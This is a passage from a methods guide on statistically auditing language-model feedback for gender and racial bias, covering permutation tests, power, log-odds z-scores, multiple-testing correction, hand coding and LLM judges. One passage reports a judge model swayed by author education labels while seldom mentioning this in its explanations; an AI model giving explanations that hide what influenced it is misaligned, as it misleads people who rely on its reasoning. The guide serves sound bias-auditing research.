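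A *mixed regression*, such as Madera and colleagues' nested model, adds a separate adjustment for each document, drawn from a common distribution. Rao and colleagues used one because each of their transcripts appeared eight times. An auditor can include these adjustments in a negative binomial model if she counts the word, or in a logistic regression, which models the odds, if she records only whether the word appears. She can also require two methods to show a difference, as Rickman did with a chi-squared test and a regression.

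### Shuffling the labels

A *permutation test* needs fewer assumptions about how words are distributed. If the label has no effect, the auditor could swap the labels "female" and "male" among the evaluations without changing anything that matters. So she can do exactly that and see what gaps arise:

1. Calculate the real gap, here 5 percentage points.
2. Put all 1,200 evaluations together, shuffle them, and call 600 of them A and the rest B.
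3. Calculate the gap for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times, and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one in either direction.

The p-value is this count plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one. If 87 of 10,000 shuffles reached 5 points, the p-value would be 88/10,001, or 0.0088. Adding one counts the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value is never zero.

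The auditor must shuffle whole texts, because shuffling separate words would destroy the clustering. Mildenberger compared 1,844 transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates from two decades. A standard test that treats each word as an independent draw found that about 40 percent of some 193,000 different words were significantly more common in one decade. He then assigned the transcripts to the two groups at random, a hundred times, so that any difference was due to chance. About 5 percent of words should then have come out as significant, but in most of the shuffles many more did. In two small collections of Reuters news stories, the p-value for "acquire" was 0.0003 with the standard test and about 0.005 when he shuffled whole stories.

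How to shuffle depends on the design. With 20 evaluations per essay, all 20 must keep the same label, so the auditor shuffles the labels of the 60 essays. With matched pairs, she flips a coin for each essay to decide whether to swap its two evaluations. Only the 70 essays whose evaluations differ can affect the result. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.0004, close to the p-value from McNemar's test.

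The method still requires comparable texts. If group A's evaluations are longer, shuffling will even out the lengths between groups, so a small p-value may reflect the original difference in length rather than a difference in vocabulary.

### How many texts are enough

*Power* is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if there really is one of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80 percent. For true rates of 15 and 10 percent and the usual significance threshold of 0.05, the number of texts needed in each group is roughly:

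> (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.15 − 0.10)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The result is just over 680 texts per group, and a more exact formula gives about 685. The example with 600 independent texts per group was therefore slightly too small, with a power of about 75 percent. Smaller gaps need far more data. Detecting a difference between 12.5 percent and 10 percent would take about 2,500 texts per group.

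If the auditor draws several evaluations of each essay, she multiplies 685 by the design effect. With a correlation of 0.1 and separate essays for each group:

| Evaluations per essay | Essays per group | Evaluations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 685 | 685 |
| 5 | 192 | 960 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 75 | 7,500 |

Going from one evaluation per essay to five saves almost 500 essays per group with little extra work. Going from 20 to 100 saves only 25 essays per group and requires 5,500 more evaluations. Matching helps more, because if pairs of evaluations overlapped as much as in the earlier example, about 365 essays, each evaluated once under each label, would be enough.

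If the true gap were 5 percentage points, the study with 30 essays per group would have only about a one in three chance of detecting it. Any significant result would also overstate the gap, because with so little independent evidence, the observed gap would have to reach about 6.4 points to be significant.

### Significance and size

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, so it measures neither on its own. Suppose a model uses "commendable" in 10.5 percent of 60,000 evaluations for one group and 10 percent of 60,000 for the other. The p-value is about 0.004, smaller than the 0.009 in the first example, although the gap is a tenth as large. If each group has 40 evaluations and the word appears in 6 for one group and 4 for the other, the rates are 15 and 10 percent, as in the first example, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.74. *Language Model Evaluation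 Beyond Perplexity* (2021), which compares the statistics of human and model text, calls extreme sensitivity to sample size a major drawback of the chi-squared test.

An auditor should therefore report the two rates and an interval for the gap as well as the p-value. In the first example, the gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 8.7. About five more of every 100 students get the word when the prompt labels them "female" instead of "male", though the true number could be as low as one or as high as nine. The word is 50 percent more frequent at a rate of 15 percent than at 10 percent, but the odds ratio is 1.59, which is easy to misread as "59 percent more often". The odds ratio and the ratio of the rates differ more when the word is common. Rates of 60 and 50 percent give an odds ratio of 1.5, although the word is only 20 percent more frequent in one group.

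A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the groups are treated equally. With 20 evaluations of each of 60 essays, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.88 to 2.87, which is compatible with no difference but also with odds nearly three times as high for girls. To conclude that any difference is negligible, the auditor would have to decide beforehand how large a gap she would ignore, then collect enough essays to bring the whole interval within that limit.

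## Finding unequal words that nobody chose in advance

If a model uses "commendable" equally often for everyone but calls girls' essays "heartfelt" and boys' essays "rigorous", an auditor who tests only "commendable" will find no difference. To catch the other words, she has to compare the whole vocabulary, often several thousand words, and work out which differences are too large to be due to chance.

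### What a fixed list misses

Many researchers count words from a list drawn up beforehand, such as the standout adjectives in studies of recommendation letters. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) shows how misleading this can be. The researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 describe imaginary people, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself", and counted words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and white Americans.

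The models used only the positive-sounding words on the lists, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never the harshest ones, such as "lazy" and "violent". GPT-3.5 also used more words from the list of Black stereotypes when it described white people than when it described Black people. Someone who relied on the lists might have concluded that GPT-3.5 didn't stereotype Black people. Cheng and colleagues then searched the whole vocabulary and found other patterns, such as frequent use of "resilience" in descriptions of Black women.

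### Why raw ratios favour rare words

Ranking words by their rate in one group divided by their rate in the other is the obvious way to search, but it can put irrelevant words above relevant ones. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, tried a version of this on speeches about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. The odds that a Republican would use "baby" or a variant of it were 5.4 times a Democrat's, which makes sense, but for "April" they were 7.4 times a Democrat's. Words that only one party used came first because their ratio is infinite, and they included "bankruptcy" for the Democrats and "Chinese" for the Republicans.

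Rare words rank highest by ratio because chance alone can easily put all their occurrences in one group. If a word occurs four times in total across two equally long groups of texts, the probability that all four fall in the same group is 1 in 8. Among 1,000 such words, about 125 would have an infinite ratio even if the groups' texts didn't really differ.

Subtracting one rate from the other causes the opposite problem. The top of the list fills with very common words, such as "to" for the Democrats and "the" for the Republicans, because their rates vary most in absolute terms. Many analysts delete such words, but Monroe and colleagues point out that this would remove "her", which matters in a debate about abortion, and leave "Senate", which doesn't. Setting a minimum count to exclude rare words doesn't solve the problem either, because words just above the minimum then fill the top of the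 list.

### The log-odds z-score

A better ranking takes account of how uncertain each difference is. The method that Monroe and colleagues recommend starts from the logarithm of the word's odds ratio and steadies it with a *prior*, which works like imaginary text added to both groups:

> δ = log[(a + α) / (n_A + α₀ − a − α)] − log[(b + α) / (n_B + α₀ − b − α)]

Here a and b are the word's counts in group A's and group B's texts, and n_A and n_B are the total numbers of words in those texts. The imaginary text is α₀ words long and contains the word α times. Each fraction divides the word's occurrences by the number of all other words, which gives the odds of the word. A positive δ means the word is more common in group A's texts.

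Statisticians call this a Dirichlet prior, after a probability distribution for sets of proportions. It is *informative* if α reflects how common each word normally is, so "the" gets far more imaginary occurrences than "commendable". An uninformative prior gives every word the same small number of them.

The variance of δ is approximately:

> σ² = 1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)

The *log-odds z-score* is δ divided by its standard error, σ. A z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05 when a single word is chosen in advance, the prior is small, and the word's occurrences are independent.

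Suppose each group has 600 evaluations of 200 words, or 120,000 words in total. In this invented example, "commendable" occurs 96 times in group A and 62 times in group B. For the prior, the auditor uses a collection of other feedback in which the word makes up 5 of every 10,000 words, and gives it the weight of 10,000 words:

> δ = log(101 / 129,899) − log(67 / 129,933) = 0.411
>
> σ = √(1/101 + 1/67) = 0.158
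>
> z = 0.411 / 0.158 = 2.6

Suppose "sprightly" occurs 4 times in group A and never in group B, and 0.1 times per 10,000 words in the other feedback. Its odds ratio is 41, against 1.5 for "commendable". But the variance of its log odds ratio is 1/4.1 + 1/0.1, or more than 10, so the standard error is 3.2. This gives "sprightly" a z-score of only 1.2, which ranks it well below "commendable".

### How the prior decides the result

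The auditor could instead build the prior from the evaluations themselves, by pooling both groups' texts. "Commendable" would then have 158 imaginary occurrences in 240,000 words, and its z-score would fall below 1.96:

| Word | Occurrences in A and B | Prior | Odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "commendable" | 96 and 62 | 5 in 10,000 | 1.51 | 2.6 |
| "sprightly" | 4 and 0 | 0.1 in 10,000 | 41 | 1.2 |
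| "commendable" | 96 and 62 | 158 in 240,000 | 1.15 | 1.6 |

The evaluations are the same in the first and last rows, but the pooled prior adds 158 occurrences to each group, more than either group really had. Since it adds the same number to both, it makes them look more alike. When the groups' texts are equally long and the difference is moderate, the z-score is close to:

> (a − b) / √(a + b + 2α)

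The difference is 34 occurrences with either prior, but the auditor divides it by the square root of 168 with the smaller prior and by the square root of 474 with the larger one.

Using the full pooled counts as the prior divides most words' z-scores by about 1.7, the square root of 3. To pass 1.96, a word would then need a z-score of about 3.4 without the prior (a p-value of about 0.0007). Tan and colleagues built their prior by pooling the counts from the two sets of feedback they compared. If they used those counts at full size, their threshold of 1.96 was much stricter than it looks, and a word missing from their lists may still differ between groups.

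The prior's source matters as well as its size. A pooled prior shrinks nearly all the z-scores by the same factor, so the list gets shorter but its order hardly changes. Monroe and colleagues took their prior from Senate speeches on many topics and gave it the weight of 500 words per party per day. This added many imaginary occurrences of "the" but few of words specific to abortion. As a result, "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the twenty most Republican words, and words such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced them.

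Researchers have since used many different priors. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (Nakandala, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2016) compared chat messages to male and female streamers on Twitch, using a prior taken from more than a billion messages across the whole platform. An analyst who doesn't think about the prior can also end up with the software's default. *Tidy Log Odds* (Silge and Schnoebelen, 2022) describes an R package whose default prior comes from the data under study.

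In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) built their prior from a standard collection of English texts and the model's own output. They chose this mixture because it gave the best-looking list of words, and they tuned the method so that words such as "the" wouldn't come out as significant. This is reasonable for exploration, but a researcher who adjusts the prior until the list looks right may get one that fits what she already believed. It is safer to fix the prior before looking at any results, then repeat the analysis with priors half and twice as large.

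### Thousands of tests at once

When an auditor tests one word at the 0.05 level, she accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If she tests 5,000 words and the label affects none of them, about 250 will still appear significant. (The number is usually somewhat lower because the rarest words can't reach the threshold.) She could easily find twenty words among those 250 that seem to form a stereotype.

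A large prior reduces these false hits. With the full pooled counts as the prior, about 3 or 4 of the 5,000 words would pass 1.96 by chance. But that number depends on the size of the prior, which the auditor chose for another reason, and it would still grow with the number of words tested.

Tan and colleagues used a z-score threshold of 1.96, required a word to occur at least 30 times, and ran the comparison separately for each of their four models. They focused on words that were significant for more than one model. If each model produced false positives for a random 5 percent of 5,000 words, about 70 words would still pass for at least two models. Their published lists include only the twenty words with the highest z-scores, which are less likely to be flukes than words that barely passed.

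The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which two statisticians published in 1995, limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among the differences declared significant. To keep this rate at or below 5 percent, the auditor takes four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the first p-value a cut-off of 0.05/m, the second 2 × 0.05/m, the third 3 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of words tested.
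3. Find the last p-value in the list that is no larger than its cut-off.
4. Declare that word and every word above it significant.

With ten words and invented p-values, the cut-offs rise in steps of 0.005:

| Word | p-value | Cut-off | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| "commendable" | 0.009 | 0.010 | Yes |
| "effort" | 0.017 | 0.015 | Yes |
| "neat" | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
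| "rigorous" | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |
| "clear" | 0.060 | 0.030 | No |
| "detail" | 0.210 | 0.035 | No |
| "argument" | 0.380 | 0.040 | No |
| "paragraph" | 0.620 | 0.045 | No |
| "evidence" | 0.850 | 0.050 | No |

"Neat" is the last word whose p-value is within its cut-off, so the first four words are significant. This includes "effort", although its p-value is above its own cut-off. "Rigorous" would have been significant if the auditor had tested it alone. The older Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/10, or 0.005, and would keep only "wonderful". Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding, which makes sense if a single error would be serious. In a search for leads, a few false ones usually do little harm.

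Searching a whole vocabulary requires much stronger evidence for each word. With 5,000 words, the first cut-off is 0.00001. The z-score of 2.6 for "commendable" corresponds to a p-value of about 0.009, which would be significant only if the procedure found more than 900 significant words. An auditor who had chosen the word in advance could have reported the same result as fairly strong evidence.

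The procedure's guarantee holds if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Tests on the words in an evaluation don't always meet this condition, since a model that writes "excellent" may be less likely to write "commendable" in the same sentence. A stricter version works for any relationship between the tests, but for 5,000 words it divides every cut-off by about 9.

Before trusting any list, the auditor can also compare two sets of evaluations with the same label. If comparing "male" with "male" gives 200 significant words and comparing "female" with "male" gives 220, most of the second list is probably noise. Monroe and colleagues ran a similar check on senators' speeches congratulating sports teams, where they expected no difference between the parties. They used a different prior, which sets most differences to exactly zero, and only a few words remained, all with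 very small differences.

### Words that a few texts repeat

Neither the z-score nor the correction for many tests allows for a word's uses being clustered in a few texts, so a few repetitive texts can put a word high on the list. Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016) give an extreme example from British fiction in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in books by men (56.7 per million words) and 169 times in books by women (20.2 per million). Without a prior, these figures give a z-score of about 11. But only five of the 409 books contain the name, and one of them contains all 408 of the men's uses. Their t-test comparing the rates book by book gave a p-value of 0.44.

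A higher threshold wouldn't solve this, because the error is large for words that cluster and small for words that don't. Nakandala and colleagues kept only words that appeared in at least 100 of their 400 Twitch channels, including at least 20 women's and 20 men's channels. This removes jokes and names peculiar to a few channels, but it would also remove an insult that viewers used only in women's channels.

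A sounder approach is to rank the words by z-score but calculate the p-values by shuffling the labels of whole texts. Testing 5,000 words this way requires about 100,000 shuffles. With only 10,000, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, which is ten times the first Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off, so a single word could never pass on its own.

### Confirming the list on other essays

Another way to guard against false findings is to search one part of the data and test the results on the rest. With 600 essays, each evaluated under both labels, the auditor randomly assigns 300 to each half, keeping both evaluations of an essay together. She can explore the first half freely, including reading the texts and deciding whether to count "commend" with "commendable". She then writes down a shortlist with a predicted direction for each word and tests only those words in the second half.

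If the label has no effect, about 250 of 5,000 words will pass in the first half. Only about 6 of those will pass again in the same direction, since each has a 2.5 percent chance. If she tests only the top 20 in the second half and corrects for 20 tests, a false finding becomes unlikely. Words clustered in a few texts also tend to drop out, because those texts are unlikely to be spread evenly between the halves.

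However, each half contains less evidence. In the example, "commendable" had a z-score of about 2.7 without a prior. If that reflected the true difference, the expected z-score in half the data would be about 1.9, and the word would pass 1.96 in both halves less than a quarter of the time. This is a serious loss when the texts are historical documents, but an auditor studying a language model can have it write more evaluations, which should be of new essays rather than the old ones.

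The auditor can also learn how widely a result applies by making the two halves differ in some relevant way. Tan and colleagues used essays on two topics, half about community service and half about a landform on Mars. The top words from the two topics overlapped by 63 to 72 percent for labels about learning needs and motivation, but only 24 to 38 percent for labels about race and gender. They counted only exact matches and found that many of the remaining words were near-synonyms. Still, an individual word on a list for race or gender may well depend on the essay topic.

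Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, looked for words in a piece of advice that were associated with a change in an AI agent's next action. They ranked each word by the lower of its z-scores on two separate tasks. "Fails" scored 48.9 on one task and 14.7 on the other, so they ranked it by the 14.7. A word that is distinctive on only one task therefore gets a low rank. Both tasks helped to choose the words, so a high score on both isn't a true confirmation.

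### Marked words and unmarked defaults

Cheng and colleagues used the log-odds z-score to build Marked Words, a method for studying stereotypes. The name comes from linguistics, where an English plural is called "marked" because it usually has an added -s, and the plain singular is "unmarked". People often treat social groups in a similar way, for example by mentioning a person's race only if the person isn't white. Cheng and colleagues took "White" and "man" as the unmarked groups because earlier research had found that they are the defaults in web text.

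The researchers generated 2,700 descriptions, 90 from each of the two models for each of 15 combinations of race and gender. For a single group, such as Black people, they kept the words with a z-score above 1.96 in a comparison with descriptions of white people. For Black women, a word had to score above 1.96 in two comparisons, one with descriptions of white people and one with descriptions of men. They took the prior from the other texts in the collection. As a check, they trained a program to recognise the groups from the descriptions after removing pronouns and direct references to race and gender. It was right 96 percent of the time for GPT-4, and the words that most influenced its decisions overlapped with the Marked Words lists.

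None of the main words Cheng and colleagues found was negative according to a program that scores sentiment. They argue that such words can still do harm, and use Grice's idea of relevance to explain one way they do. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was a top word only for women and "powerful" only for Black people. When a speaker mentions a quality only for a group historically denied it, the listener may infer that the quality is unusual in that group. "Good, for a woman" works in much the same way, but the comparison is explicit.

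The method measures something different when applied to feedback. A persona prompt asks the model to describe a member of a group, so one would expect the group to affect the words. Feedback is about the essay, which is the same whoever wrote it, so a difference in wording is harder to excuse if the label causes it.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, used the method to compare ways of writing persona prompts. They had five open models write self-descriptions and social media profiles as members of 15 groups, removed group terms that the models had copied from the prompt, and counted the marked words. Nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas tended to have the most. The models used fewer marked words when the prompt gave a name, such as "Ms. Hernandez", than when it stated the group. They also used fewer when the prompt presented the details as an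 interview.

A lower count doesn't necessarily mean less stereotyping. Counts are comparable only between sets of similar size, because more text produces more significant words. The models also may not have associated a name with the group it was meant to suggest. Lutz and colleagues note that not every marked word reflects a stereotype.

### Choosing the comparison group

A list of distinctive words depends on the texts the auditor chooses for comparison. Suppose she also runs her prompts with no label and finds "commendable" 95 times in 120,000 words. The word is about as common in the girls' evaluations (96 times) but less common in the boys' (62 times), so the label "male" makes the model use it less, while "female" has almost no effect. If she had compared only the girls' evaluations with the boys', she might have reported that the label "female" makes the model use the word more.

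Tan and colleagues compared students labelled Black, Hispanic or Asian with students labelled white, and female students with male ones, but they compared English learners and students with learning disabilities to students with no label. The choice of comparison matters because labelling a student as part of a default group also changes the feedback. Compared with no label, "The student is Black / African American" raised the share of words typical of feedback to Black students by 180 percent, but "The student is White" also raised it by 34 percent. A comparison with unlabelled feedback would therefore attribute to the label "Black" some of the change that any racial label causes. A comparison with white students avoids this, but hides any change that both labels produce. Running all three prompts (Black, white and no label) takes little extra work and shows both the shared change and the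 difference between the labels.

A third option is to compare each group with all the others combined, as *InsideOut* (2025) does for interview scripts about people from different cultures. This avoids having to choose a default group, but a word's score then depends on which other groups are in the study. If the model calls both Hispanic and Asian students' writing "polished", including each group lowers the word's score for the other.

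The combined groups also have far more text, and the formula in *InsideOut* compares raw counts without adjusting for this. If ten groups have equally long texts and each group uses a certain word 100 times, the formula gives that word a z-score of about −21 for every group, although they all use it equally often. A word that every group uses 10 times gets about −6.6, so it ranks as more distinctive only because it is rarer. The formula that Monroe and colleagues recommend avoids this by adjusting for the length of each set of texts.

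With only two groups, swapping them reverses the sign of each difference but not its size. Cheng and colleagues' method keeps only the words that are more common for the marked group, which makes sense for finding stereotypes. An auditor looking for faint praise should also read the words that are less common for that group. If "excellent" is much less common in the girls' evaluations, they may contain weaker praise even when no single replacement, such as "commendable", is common enough to stand out.

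## Checking what the word means in its sentence

Counting "commendable" puts "commendable rigour" and "a commendable effort" in the same total, so an auditor also has to read the sentences.

In the invented example with 1,200 essays, the word appeared in 90 of the 600 evaluations labelled "female" (group A) and 60 of the 600 labelled "male" (group B). Suppose the auditor reads all 150. In group A, 54 of them praise mere effort or follow the word with a reservation that lowers the standard, such as "given her background". In group B, 18 do. The table calls these uses "slighting" and the others "plain":

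| | Slighting | Plain | No "commendable" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 54 | 36 | 510 | 600 |
| Group B | 18 | 42 | 540 | 600 |

The slighting uses appear in 9 percent of the girls' evaluations and 3 percent of the boys'. The odds ratio is 3.2 (95 percent interval 1.9 to 5.5), compared with 1.59 for all uses of the word. Plain praise is slightly more common for the boys, so counting all uses together understated the problem.

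The word count could just as easily have overstated the gap. If 18 uses had been slighting in each group, all 30 of the extra uses in group A would have been plain praise, and girls would have been slighted no more often than boys. Equal word counts can mislead too, since 60 uses in each group could include 54 slights for girls and 18 for boys.

The auditor should divide by all 600 evaluations, not just those that contain the word. If 30 percent of the uses were slighting in each group, the treatment would look equal, but 27 girls and 18 boys would have received a slight.

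She should also read a sample of the evaluations that don't contain the word "commendable". If the model writes "a good effort" for boys wherever it writes "a commendable effort" for girls, the two groups get equally faint praise in different words.

### A word that models overuse

Language models overuse "commendable", or at least they did in 2024. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) studied peer reviews. In reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, "commendable" was 9.8 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before. Reviews for the Nature journals showed no similar trend. To see whether language models were responsible, the researchers had a model write reviews and compared its adjectives with those in reviews by people. The resulting list of 100 adjectives that models overuse, reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding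 Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), begins with "commendable" and includes "laudable" and "admirable".

Liang and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT wrote or substantially changed 10.6 percent of the sentences in the ICLR reviews. If those sentences account for the whole increase in "commendable", they must have contained the word roughly 80 times as often as the sentences people wrote themselves.

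Overuse makes a word less informative, but it isn't bias unless it depends on the student's group. Suppose a teacher uses "commendable" for 30 percent of middling essays and 5 percent of excellent ones. A reader who sees the word has good reason to think the essay is middling. If a model uses it for 40 percent of both, the reader can't use the word to tell them apart.

A model can also overuse a word for everyone and still use it more for one group, so the auditor has to compare groups anyway. She should test the model that people currently use, because these habits differ between models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) counts stock criticisms, such as a call for "more detailed" analysis, in model-written reviews of 50 papers. Each phrase appeared in Llama's reviews of 9 to 37 papers, Qwen's reviews of 2 to 24 and GPT's reviews of 0 to 8.

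Evidence from more recent reviews doesn't settle whether models still use "commendable" unusually often. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to ICLR 2025 but identified AI-assisted reviews with the 2024 method, which looks for the vocabulary of older models and so can't independently show which words newer ones use unusually often. *Large Language Models Penetration in Scholarly Writing and Peer Review* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reviews by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus were more positive in tone than human reviews. A newer model's reviews might therefore still be warm without "commendable", perhaps with a different adjective in its place.

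### Coding the sentences by hand

The most trustworthy way to sort the uses is to have people do it, with written rules and without knowing which group each text describes. A set of rules, or rubric, for "commendable" might look like this, with invented examples:

| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise for the finished work | "The essay tests each claim with commendable rigour." |
| Praise for effort alone | "This is a commendable effort." |
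| Praise by a lower standard | "The essay is commendable, given the student's background." |
| Praise beside an open criticism | "The research is commendable, but the argument fails." |
| Quotation from the essay | "You call the mayor's decision 'commendable' without saying why." |
| Unclear | "Commendable!" |

Only praise for effort alone and praise by a lower standard count as slighting. The coders need to see the whole evaluation, because the next sentence may change the meaning. The auditor then takes these steps:

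1. Try the rubric on practice texts, revise it where coders disagree, and then leave it alone.
2. Replace names, pronouns and other group words in the real texts with neutral ones, and mix the two groups together.
3. Have two people code every text separately.
4. Measure how well they agree before they discuss anything.
5. Have a third person decide the cases on which they differ.

Asking the coders to guess each student's gender is also worthwhile. If they are right much more than half the time, the texts still contain clues to it.

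The usual measure of agreement is *kappa*, which allows for the agreement one would expect by chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose one coder marks 72 of the 150 texts as slighting, the other marks 74, and they agree on 128 texts, or 85 percent. If they had marked the same numbers of texts at random, they would have agreed on about 50 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.7. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

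The same raw agreement can be much less impressive when slights are rare. For *Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020), two trained coders read 10,637 paragraphs from news stories about refugees, homeless people and other vulnerable groups, and marked each as condescending, borderline or neither. They agreed on 86 percent, but kappa was only 0.41, because most paragraphs were plainly not condescending and so were easy to agree on. Kappa rose to 0.61 when the researchers left out paragraphs that either coder had called borderline.

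Low agreement may mean that the rubric is vague or that readers interpret the phrase differently. In either case, the auditor should report her result with and without the borderline texts. If the gap between girls and boys depends on those texts, it is weak evidence of a slight.

### Classifiers and sentiment scores

Hand coding is slow, so researchers have trained programs called classifiers on examples labelled by people to recognise condescension. The best one Pérez-Almendros and colleagues tried was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. It found 69 percent of the condescending paragraphs, and 73 percent of the paragraphs it flagged were condescending. Its F1 score, the standard summary of these two figures, was 71 out of 100.

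The classifier did worst on the kind of condescension closest to a backhanded compliment. This kind, called "the poorer, the merrier", praises people merely because they are in hardship, as in "refugees are wonderful people". F1 was about 20 for this kind, against 89 for language that places a generous helper above the people in need. But human coders agreed better on it than on any other kind. The data included only 64 examples, so the classifier may have had too few to learn from.

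Programs that look for hostile words can miss condescension phrased as praise. *PclGPT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a widely used toxicity scorer gave condescending text much lower scores than hate speech. One of the paper's examples is "It's truly admirable how they keep striving despite their humble beginnings", in which every judgement is favourable. Sentiment programs can fail for the same reason.

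Wang and colleagues also found that general-purpose language models did poorly without special training. On the news paragraphs, GPT-4 scored 54 and a trained RoBERTa scored 77. These figures average F1 for condescending and ordinary paragraphs, so they aren't comparable with the 71 above. Current models may do much better than GPT-4, but an auditor should check them against human coders before relying on them.

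A classifier's mistakes affect a comparison between groups differently depending on whether its error rates are the same for each group. Equal error rates tend to make a difference look smaller. Suppose a classifier misses 20 percent of the slights in the invented example and wrongly flags 10 percent of the plain uses, for both girls and boys. It would report about 47 slights for girls and 19 for boys, and the odds ratio would fall from 3.2 to 2.6.

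A classifier can create a false difference between groups if it misses more slights in one group than in the other. Suppose girls and boys each received 40 slights. A classifier that caught 80 percent of the girls' and 50 percent of the boys' would report 32 for girls and 20 for boys. This is a realistic risk, since the classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested were better at detecting condescension towards poor families and homeless people than towards migrants.

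### Language models as judges

An auditor can also have a language model code the texts using the rubric. Researchers call this model a judge. It is cheap enough to use on every evaluation, but it may treat the groups differently, which is the same fault the auditor is looking for in the model that wrote the evaluations.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with six models, including GPT-4o, on 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. The models chose the better text in each pair, with each text followed by a made-up statement about its author, and then chose again with the statements swapped. Swapping the stated genders made little difference, changing how often a model chose the first text by at most about 6 percentage points, in no consistent direction.

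Education had a much larger effect. Qwen3-235B chose the first story 74 percentage points more often when its author was labelled educated and the other author uneducated than when the labels were swapped. Yet it mentioned education in only 13 percent of its explanations for the stories. Reading a judge's reasons is therefore a poor way to tell whether a label has influenced it.

A better test is to give the judge each text twice, changing only the group words. "Her commendable effort" and "his commendable effort" should get the same code. Suppose the auditor does this with all 150 texts and the two versions get different codes in 12 of them. In 10, the judge codes only the girl's version as slighting, and in 2, only the boy's. If the judge were unbiased, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. The auditor would have reason to suspect bias, and should hide the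 group from the judge or go back to human coders.

If the judge is quicker to see a slight in praise of girls, it could create a difference between the groups where none exists. Suppose each group's evaluations use "commendable" 60 times, and 18 of those uses are backhanded. If the judge correctly flags those 18 in both groups but also wrongly flags a third of the other 42 uses for girls, the counts would be 32 for girls and 18 for boys, with a p-value of about 0.04.

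Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*. They asked 13 models for persuasive messages and arguments, with prompts that differed only in whether the recipient was male or female. GPT-4o then compared the two versions on 19 qualities, such as warmth and directness. All 13 models wrote more warmly to women and more directly to men.

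The researchers checked whether the judge was just reacting to words such as "woman" by replacing the gendered words in one model's texts with neutral ones and having GPT-4o score the texts again. The ranking of the 19 differences hardly changed. The original and neutral results correlated at 0.991 for messages and 0.987 for arguments, where 1 means an identical order. The arguments are the harder test because 98 percent of those written for women contained a gendered word, compared with 11 percent of the messages.

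This is good evidence that gendered words didn't produce the pattern, but weaker evidence about the size of the differences. If neutral wording had halved all 19 differences, their order would have stayed the same and the correlation would still have been 1. An auditor who repeats the check should compare the sizes too.

Pauli and colleagues also tried a different judge, whose scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.85 and 0.81, and showed texts to people, who noticed the same broad difference. When the researchers reversed the order of the texts, GPT-4o's scores were consistent in only 75 percent of cases for messages and 81 percent for arguments. They averaged the scores from the two orders to cancel any preference for whichever text came first.

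### ChatGPT and the user's name

OpenAI ran into the problem of a suspicious judge when it studied whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their names. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took about 1.1 million opening messages from real chats and had six models answer them as if they came from users with different names. The models received each name through ChatGPT's stored memories or the user's profile, as they can in ordinary use. GPT-4o acted as the judge.

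At first the researchers told the judge which reply had gone to which group, and it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the groups, it often labeled the swapped pair harmful too, which contradicted its first verdict. They reduced the problem by hiding the groups and asking the judge to work out which reply would fit the stereotype. They also subtracted the number of pairs that ran against a stereotype from the number that matched one, since chance would produce both equally often.

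By this measure, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs of replies to a random sample of chats. The rate was higher when people asked for a story, and exceeded 2 percent for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The judge's scores showed no significant difference in the quality of replies. Its scores for gender stereotypes agreed well with human ratings on 50 pairs (a correlation of 0.86).

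A further analysis looked for differences nobody had anticipated, as a search of the whole vocabulary does for single words. The judge read seven pairs of replies at a time and suggested short descriptions of how they differed. It then merged the duplicates and decided which reply in each pair fitted each description better. The researchers kept the descriptions whose fit differed significantly after a Bonferroni correction. The sample of general chats had 100,000 messages.

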